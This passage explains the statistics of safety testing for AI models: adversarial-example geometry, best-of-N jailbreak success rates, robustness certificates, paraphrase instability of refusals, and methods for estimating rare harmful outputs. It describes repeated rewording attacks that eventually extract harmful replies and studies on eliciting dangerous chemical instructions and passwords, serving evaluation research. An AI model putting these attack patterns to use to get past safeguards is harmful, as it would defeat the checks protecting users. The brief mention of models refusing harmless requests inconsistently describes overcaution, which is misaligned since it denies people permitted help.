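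The researchers compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. At the error rates they could measure, the mean distance from an ordinary input to the nearest error was always close to the maximum that the theorem allows. This suggests that the errors formed compact regions, since errors scattered over the sphere would have been closer to ordinary inputs.

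Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied a related theorem to real images. Take one image and make many copies, adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the copies, and $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is at most

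$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The theorem makes no assumption about the network. The table uses $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Clean tests needed to rule out a share this high | Upper limit on the median distance to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.60 |

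Making failures 10,000 times rarer, from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, only doubles the limit. Both distances are small compared with how far noise of this strength typically moves a picture, which is 5.54 in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures consisting of 3,072 numbers each.

The limit applies only if some failures exist. If the share of failures is exactly zero, there may be none for an attacker to find at any distance. If it is one in a billion, half of the noisy copies have a failure within a distance of 0.60. Three million tests without a failure can't distinguish these two cases, though the difference is crucial for security.

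The theorem measures distance from the noisy copies, but an attacker would usually start from the original image. For a linear classifier, the formula also gives the exact distance from the original to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues found that it was a good guide for most of the images and networks they tested. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The noisy copies were at a distance of about 31 from the original. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at 0.25 from the original, and a search found one at 0.19. In a slice through the original, a misclassified noisy copy and the error found by the search, the two errors lay in the same connected region. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at only 0.024.

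### How far the geometry explains real images

Real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so a network's failures can be further from them at the same error rate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of failures for handwritten digits that contained 1 per cent of the images but was on average 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network they trained made errors on 0.7 per cent of the digits, and its failures were on average only 1.3 away, so the low error rate didn't force them to be that close. This helps explain how adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples, can push failures further away without reducing ordinary test error.

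Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested an assumption behind many of the theorems, that each class of images is spread fairly smoothly over the space. They fitted a box around the images in each class, using photographs of seeds and food as well as pictures made by image generators. As the resolution rose, the volume of the box shrank at least exponentially compared with the space around it. With the measured values, one well-known theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so it guarantees nothing about whether one exists.

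Adversarial examples still became easier to make at higher resolutions. The researchers trained 192 networks on images from 64 to 400 pixels a side, using four architectures and several defences. The most robust network on seed photographs at 400 pixels was a ResNet50 with adversarial training. Fooling this design on 90 per cent of images took a mean squared change per pixel of 0.00024 at 64 pixels, but less than a fifth of that at 400 pixels.

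Tanay and Griffin had seen no such effect when they enlarged their digits, but they used a linear classifier, and stretching a small picture adds pixels but not much detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks, but the pattern is worrying for a tester either way.

### Why "regions or points" is the wrong test

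Adversarial examples are consistent with the idea that failures come in regions, but they show that a region can be hard to hit. In 500 dimensions, a single round cap on a sphere can stretch most of the way from the pole to the equator, contain only a millionth of the surface, and still be a short step from nearly every point. In two dimensions, a tiny region can be close to everything only if it is something like a thin web. So the blocks and strips of a two-dimensional test program are a poor guide to what a region looks like in a network with thousands of inputs.

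It is more useful to ask how likely a random input is to fail, how far a typical input is from a failure, and how easily someone can find one. On the spheres, 20 million clean tests correctly showed that random inputs almost never fail. But they did not measure how far away the failures were or how hard they were to find. A search with access to the network's internals needed at most 1,000 steps to find one.

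By the same reasoning, failures that look separate on a map of only two traits of a prompt may belong to one connected region, just as a flat cut across the fingers of a hand shows separate discs. Munshi and colleagues described the failures of GPT-OSS-20B as fragmented because safe and failing cells were mixed together on their two-dimensional grid, but those failures could be connected through traits the grid didn't record.

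### From pixels to words

The argument that every failure has failing neighbours doesn't apply to prompts, because words, unlike the pixels of an image, can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. The usual measure of distance between two sequences of symbols is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ.

Versions of the distance theorem exist for this measure too. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extends the results to any product space, in which each symbol is drawn independently. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) shows that in such a space, changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ symbols is enough to reach the failure set from most inputs, as long as failures are not too rare. It also gives an efficient algorithm for finding the changes. Ignoring a constant factor, $\sqrt{n}$ is 10 words in a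 prompt of 100 and 100 words in a prompt of 10,000, so the share of the prompt that an attacker has to change falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

The main assumption doesn't hold for real language, because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. Replacing ten words in a hundred may also turn a dangerous request into nonsense or a harmless request, and then a different answer isn't a failure. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that dividing a high-dimensional space into a limited number of labelled regions naturally produces failures a few coordinates away. But its coordinates are continuous numbers, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to words. The theorems make it plausible that most prompts have failing prompts close to them, but they don't prove this for any language model.

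### What random rewording finds

There is more direct evidence from experiments that vary a harmful request at random, over and over, until the model gives a harmful reply. Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that this eventually worked on many requests that had failed at first, and that the average success rate followed a regular pattern. If $S(k)$ is the share of requests that succeed within $k$ attempts, then

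$$-\log S(k) \approx a k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and on the kind of input. Once most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share that the model still refuses. That share follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same number.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that a power-law decline is surprisingly slow. If one attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. They found this exponential pattern in each of 159 harmful requests and the power law only in the average across requests.

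This happens because requests differ enormously in how well the model resists them. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so the average comes to depend on harder and harder ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ arises when the density of requests near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and, under mild conditions, only then. This also explains why Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no very resistant requests were left to slow the change in the average.

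Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived the same law by assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests still refused after $N$ attempts is then approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

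where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. The next table uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$, values from one of their simulations, and compares the result with a model for which every request has the same average chance of success, about 9 per cent per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Still refused if requests vary | Still refused if all requests are alike |
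|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% |
| 100 | 26% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 11% | practically none |

A test that tries each request once can't distinguish between these two models or show how either will hold up against someone who tries a thousand times.

Random rewording found failures in language models within thousands of attempts or fewer, whereas a random test on the spheres had less than one chance in several million of finding an error. For many requests, then, the failing versions were common enough that a tester could have found them by trying more versions of each request, without access to the model's internals.

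The power law doesn't show how the failing versions are arranged, because random draws hit a block of failures as often as the same number of scattered ones. It also doesn't describe the area around any single prompt, because it comes from the mixture of requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark design is partly responsible for the power law, because designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty. They also suspect that researchers pay more attention to data that show a striking pattern. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change with the set of requests or the attack.

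Some of the successes may have nothing to do with wording. Each attempt changes the request, but it also draws a new reply from the model and a new verdict from the judge. Feng and colleagues note that repeating an unchanged prompt can also succeed eventually. The judge's mistakes accumulate too. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand, then after 1,000 attempts about 63 per cent of requests that drew only safe replies will have at least one apparent success. To find out how much depends on wording, researchers would have to run each version many times and check whether some versions produce unsafe replies consistently more often than others.

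## How far a passed test speaks for similar inputs

So far, smoothness has meant only that the system behaves similarly on similar inputs. To conclude from a passed test that an untested input is also safe, the tester needs numbers for how similar the two inputs are and how much the behaviour can change between them.

Suppose that a judge gives the system's reply to each input $x$ a harm score $h(x)$ from 0 to 1, and that a reply fails if it scores 0.5 or more. The score is smooth with constant $L$ if, for any two inputs,

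$$|h(x)-h(x')| \le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. If a tested input scores 0.2, it passes with a margin $m$ of 0.3. A neighbour can fail only if its score is at least 0.3 higher, and when $L$ is 3 that takes a distance of at least 0.1. In general, no input closer than $m/L$ fails.

The argument needs a score, because a pass/fail verdict jumps at the boundary and doesn't record the margin. But even a large margin is no use without a value for $L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two networks and one picture. An ordinary network preferred its answer by a margin of 10.2, but lost all of that margin within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have an $L$ of 1 was guaranteed to keep its answer out to a distance of 0.24.

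Nobody knows a useful value of $L$ for most AI systems. Testers can measure how fast the score changes between pairs of tested inputs, but this gives only a lower bound on $L$, because the score may change faster between inputs they never tried.

### How many tests would cover everything

Suppose that a tester does know $L$, and that each passed test shows that every input within a distance of 0.1 is safe. Let each input have $d$ features with values from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two inputs be the largest difference in any one feature. Each passed test then covers a box 0.2 wide. Five boxes fit along each side of the space, so covering the whole space takes $5^d$ tests.

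| Number of features | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 40 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁶⁹ |

A smoother system doesn't help much. Even if each test covered twice the distance, 100 features would still need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ tests. Real inputs do vary in fewer ways than their size suggests. The photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers, have around 200,000 pixel values each, but *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites an estimate that their effective dimension is only about 40. That is still far too many dimensions to cover exhaustively.

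Exhaustive coverage becomes possible if the behaviour depends on only a few features. If only two of the hundred matter and the tester knows which two, 25 tests are enough. A tester who doesn't know can pick one of the five box centres at random for each of the hundred features in every test. About 360 such tests have a 95 per cent chance of covering every combination for every pair of features. If three features matter, the same chance of covering every combination for every set of three requires about 2,500 tests.

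These numbers are manageable, and they offer the best hope of using clean tests to show that failures are absent. But the tester has to justify the claim that only two or three features matter, and has to list the right ones. The plan would fail if a trigger needed ten particular words together, or if a failure depended on a trait nobody thought to vary. That second possibility is why a grid of two traits, like the one Munshi and colleagues used, can't cover a language model.

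### Guaranteeing smoothness instead of assuming it

Developers can sometimes build a system whose smoothness they can prove. The simplest method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, apply to image classifiers as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
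2. Have an ordinary classifier label each copy.
3. Return the most common label.

If the winning label has a probability $p$ above one half in a two-way vote, no change to the image shorter than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For scale, a change of length 1 could shift one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

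The method works because a small change to the image shifts all the noisy copies by the same small amount. The old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. The proof holds for any classifier used to label the copies, and it is a case of the margin argument, with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as the margin and $1/\sigma$ as $L$.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression as an upper limit on the distance to a failure. The two results are compatible because the smoothed classifier is a different system. It outputs the label given to most noisy copies of an input, so a few mislabeled copies don't change its output.

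The developer has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the rule of three applies here too. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p$ is above 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, and the radius is 1.37. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would only rise to about 2.26.

The other main method builds a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The $L$ of the whole network is then at most 1, and a single run produces both the answer and its guaranteed radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this type with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their best results with smoothing results from 2019. An image counts as certified if the network labels it correctly and provably keeps that label for every change within the radius.

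| Method | Images | Radius | Correct when unchanged | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |

At radius 1, the 2019 method certifies more ImageNet photographs than the newest Lipschitz network does, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it must run the classifier many times per image. Newer versions of smoothing use stronger components. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes one in which an image generator removes the noise before a large pretrained classifier labels the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 81 per cent of CIFAR-10 images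 at a radius of 3, compared with at most 29 per cent for earlier methods. It measures distance by adding up the changes to all the pixels, so this radius isn't comparable with those in the table. The method also calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the network, so the result depends on how good that approximation is.

Even a perfect certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong about nearby images. Somebody still has to check the answer for the original image. The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in pixel distance, so it may not cover a slight camera movement, which can change almost every pixel.

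The program that issues certificates can also have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier that declared 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits robust, although more than 1.58 per cent had adversarial examples within the certified distance. They also warn that a common shortcut for estimating $L$ approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes $L$ too small and the radius too large.

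Certificates are still useful to a red-teamer because they put a lower bound on robustness. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true share of inputs that withstand every small change is at least the certified share and at most the share that withstood the attacks tried. A clean red-team result provides only the upper figure. If 90 per cent of images survive attack and 40 per cent have certificates, nobody knows whether the 50 per cent that survived without a certificate are safe or the attack was too weak to break them.

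There is hardly any lower figure for language models, because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer's design to make $L$ finite, but when they matched an ordinary small model's accuracy, the provable upper bound on $L$ rose to $10^{264}$.

### Smooth fitting takes more parameters

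Certified networks lose accuracy partly because fitting data smoothly is harder than just fitting it. A model generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ data points. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, a model that fits them smoothly needs about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. If a model has $P$ parameters and fits noisy data more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

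$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

The proof relies on concentration of measure, like the result on spheres. In many high-dimensional spaces, a smooth function takes almost the same value at nearly every random point. So any one function with constant $L$ has only about an $e^{-nd/L^2}$ chance of matching $n$ random labels. A model with $P$ parameters can represent roughly $e^P$ different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if $P$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging gives the formula.

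Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then being trained for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. They called this kind of comparison "highly speculative", because nobody knows the right values for the dimension or the noise. Later experiments by Hu and colleagues fit the prediction loosely. On 400 ImageNet categories, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Making it deeper helped much less, and bigger networks often do better anyway.

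A network can exceed the theorem's minimum size and still be rough. The theorem also concerns the network's steepest point, which may be far from any input that matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the requirement that the data have the concentration property, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the original law with explicit constants. These include a factor of 1/512, so the steepness that the theorem guarantees is much lower than the simple formula suggests. The conclusion doesn't apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise.

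Good performance on the training data gives a tester no reason to expect a model to be smooth. If the model has too few parameters, good performance can even be a reason to expect that it isn't smooth.

### Which prompts are neighbours

All of this assumed a distance that everyone accepts. For prompts there are several candidates, and they disagree badly.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If edits are counted in words, two different prompts are at least one edit apart, so when $m/L$ is below 1, a passed test doesn't guarantee that any other prompt would pass. The margin can't exceed 0.5 on the scale used above, so a guarantee for even the nearest prompts would require an $L$ below 0.5, meaning that no single edit could raise the harm score by 0.5.

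A good model should respond very differently to some prompts that differ by only one word, such as "Help me report a stolen card" and "Help me use a stolen card." *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrases can be many edits apart, because they can replace nearly every word without changing what the user wants.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how similar two inputs are, but it can miss a negation. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the tester compares the directions of the two lists. A similarity of 1 means that they point the same way. Embeddings depend heavily on the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which get a high similarity.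 In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about research grants that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

The problem may be shared words more than negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compares reversals of a statement with faithful restatements of it. The reversal's embedding was closer to the original's in all 180 initial comparisons, but the reversals shared most of their words with the original and the restatements shared hardly any. In comparisons designed to separate word overlap from meaning, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 cases. So embeddings reflect the change in meaning, but a tester who uses them to pick neighbours will tend to pick prompts with the same words.

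Treating inputs as similar when they mean the same thing is closest to what a tester wants, but a judge has to decide whether they do, and the answer is a yes or no instead of a distance that could go into the margin formula. The decision is also partly about intent, which is often what makes a request harmful.

The choice of distance also limits what a certificate for text can guarantee. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) guarantees text classifiers' answers against a given number of character edits. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models' predictions against synonym substitutions, which is useful because a single synonym can change a prediction. Neither guarantee covers a full paraphrase.

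*RS-Del* (2023) adapts randomised smoothing to sequences by deleting parts at random, and its formula shows how much must be deleted to obtain a useful guarantee. Suppose the method deletes each word with probability 0.9 and 99 per cent of the shortened copies get the same label. If a simple majority decides the final label, up to six edits to the input cannot change it. A long file may still be recognisable after so much deletion, but a request of 20 words would be down to about two.

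### How much close variants differ

Nobody can prove smoothness for prompts, so researchers write several versions of a request and compare the results. This measures how often similar prompts produce similar results, which is weaker than a limit on how much those results can ever differ.

Suppose two models each receive 100 requests in five wordings, and each fails on 10 per cent of the 500 prompts. The first fails on every wording of ten requests, so if it passes one wording of a request, it is certain to pass the other four. The second fails on one wording of each of fifty requests. If it passes one wording, the chance that it fails another given wording of the same request is 11 per cent, slightly higher than the 10 per cent before the test. Only the first model is smooth across wordings, which the overall failure rate doesn't show.

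*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) finds both patterns in real models. It tests them on five paraphrases of each dual-use prompt, a request that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, all five replies were safe for only 53 per cent of the prompts. Some models tended to fail on all five paraphrases of a prompt, while others gave a mix of safe and unsafe replies. For GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, the prompts appeared to lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, where small changes of wording could move a reply across it. Replies to dual-use prompts are likely to be the least stable, so wording probably matters less often for clearly harmful or clearly innocent requests than these results suggest.

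Randomness accounts for some of the switching. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts repeatedly on four small open models, changing only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. For between 18 and 28 per cent of the prompts, the replies switched between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance at least once. If an experiment on paraphrases runs each wording only once, some of this random variation will look like sensitivity to wording.

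*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) points out that repeating a prompt in the same wording, however many times, cannot show how the model would respond to a different phrasing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, has 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

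That drop doesn't show that the models are unusually sensitive to wording. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen in a row 61 per cent. The drop does show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will get the whole family right. The benchmark tests ability, not safety, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, which is a sensible way to look for failures but makes them more common than in ordinary use.

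A model can also refuse a harmless request but answer a paraphrase of it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested mostly small or older models on about 10,000 prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7 per cent of them, but by the study's measure, 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals seriously contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent of Qwen's. The measure partly reflects how differently a model processes two prompts, so it can also rise when the prompts aren't very similar. The study checked that paraphrases kept the original's intent only by requiring an embedding similarity of at least 0.60, and even a negated sentence can score 0.98, as the sentences about research grants show.

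Other results suggest that models are steadier than this. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tests seven models with 12 prompt templates and finds that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when the model phrased them unexpectedly. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered questions about values consistently across paraphrases about 85 per cent of the time, one model about 90 per cent, and eight others 100 per cent. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no reliable change in four models' choices when 262 prompts about dilemmas were paraphrased. However, it compares averages, which can stay the same while choices on individual prompts switch in both directions.

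In safety tests, the margin by which a reply passes also depends on the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tests one judge model with 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, and most of the variation across models came from surface wording. A reply that passes comfortably under one version may be close to failing under another, so a tester who wants to use margins also has to measure the judge's smoothness.

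The evidence therefore supports some smoothness across wordings, though how much varies by model and type of request. That is enough to improve an estimate of how often ordinary users will see a failure, but it helps much less against an attacker, who can choose the wording. Suppose that after one clean test, 99 per cent of paraphrases of the same request would also pass. A user who types one of them at random has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but someone who tries 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

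## Estimating failure rates too low to sample

By the rule of three, a thousand tests on random inputs with no failures can bound a system's failure rate at about 0.3 per cent, however good the system is. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate much lower rates without running many more tests. These methods use information beyond pass or fail, such as how close the system came to failing. To use them, researchers also have to assume some connection between the inputs they test and the failures they haven't seen.

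### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A model that refuses a request a thousand times may still have a small chance of complying on the next try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query draws out a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, developers can calculate this probability without sampling the sentence, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, even if it is one in a trillion. Developers can therefore see which queries were most likely to produce the sentence, even if none did so in testing.

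Jones and colleagues used the ten closest queries to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. They converted each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, they assumed that for high scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of events such as record floods. The tester estimates $S$ for each of the ten queries from its rank, so the third highest of 1,000 gets about 0.003. The tester then fits a straight line through the ten points and extends it to $S = 1/n$ to get the score that the worst of $n$ queries should reach.

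On the original scale, a straight line means that the exponent of the elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the worst in 100,000. A developer who saw no harmful reply to the first 1,000 queries would still have good reason to expect one after launch.

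The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For four Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They report that the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that the remaining forecasts were often wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The forecast was too low, and so understated the risk, in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72 per cent.

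Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the replies that contained a key word. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

The method requires test queries from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, set out two conditions for using the straight line. The highest scores must follow such a line, and the test set must be large enough to reach the part where they do. When both conditions hold, the forecast tends to be somewhat too high. It can be too low when a rare kind of query is much more dangerous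 than the rest and is missing from the test set.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation deliberately. In one experiment, a small language model had to protect a password against many moderate attempts to extract it and a few much stronger ones. In an illustrative run, the line predicted that the worst query would have a 35 per cent chance of obtaining the password, but the actual chance was 93 per cent. In another experiment, a program had to find its way across a grid, and layouts full of traps made up about 0.15 per cent of tasks. At that rate, 86 per cent of test sets with 100 tasks contain no such layout, while 2,000 deployment tasks contain three on average.

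They also tried training models to fail more predictably. Models trained only for accurate forecasts often became predictable by getting worse, so the researchers blocked changes that would raise the risk on any task. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But the training pool included the rare strong attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for kinds of attack nobody has thought of.

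### Climbing through levels of severity

Engineers use a technique called subset simulation to estimate the risk of rare structural failures. It replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely steps. If $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each containing all the later ones, and $F_m$ is the failure itself, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

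Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to language models with a method called RARETRAP. One of the failures they studied is a runaway reply of at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which wastes computing power. The method works as follows:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each reply.
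2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that were kept, and accept a changed prompt only if its reply still passes the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again, which takes 900 new queries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the current prompts produce the failure.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, this took four levels.

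| Level | New queries | Reply length to reach | Share of prompts that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 878 tokens | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,719 tokens | 0.1 |
| 3 | 900 | 8,118 tokens | 0.1 |
| 4 | 900 | 20,000 tokens | 0.335 |

The estimated failure rate is the product of the last column,

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 3.35 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about one prompt in 3,000, from 3,700 queries. Sending 3,700 random prompts would have produced 1.2 failures on average, and none at all 29 per cent of the time. At this rate, then, the main gain is a larger number of failures to count and study. The saving grows as failures become rarer. If every level worked equally well, a rate of one in a million would take about 5,500 queries, while random testing needs three million clean results just to bound the rate there.

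The use of levels assumes a kind of smoothness. Because the method moves only by small changes, prompts that produce long replies must have neighbours that produce longer ones, all the way up to the failure. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed closely with direct sampling in four cases, but they did not check the much lower rates for which the method would be most useful. They also warn that ties, such as many replies of exactly the same length, can bias the result.

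The rate also depends heavily on where the random prompts come from. RARETRAP turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" language model. Changing the surrogate changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced runaway replies to 54.5 per cent of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.93 per cent when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Each figure holds only for its own distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say that neither is an estimate of how often the failure happens in real use.

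### Making failures more common, then correcting for it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started much of this work by asking how to estimate a probability when a random sample would almost always contain no failures. One answer is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution $q$ in which failures are common, and weights each failure by how much less likely it was under the original distribution $p$:

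$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

For example, if 20 per cent of inputs sampled from $q$ fail, and each failing input is 2,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, the failure rate under $p$ is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

Wu and Hilton tested this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to learn the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their importance sampling methods searched for prompts that produced the token, so these methods needed to find at least one such prompt.

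Another method doesn't need a failing prompt. The tester records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts vary independently. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, but both did better than random sampling.

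Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt for the rarest tokens and then gives an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. The independence assumption tends instead to make rare outputs look too common. Parulekar and Liu's method works through successive levels, as RARETRAP does, but it changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. This avoids searching through text, but the method's accuracy depends on how well the researchers have modelled the normal range of that activity.

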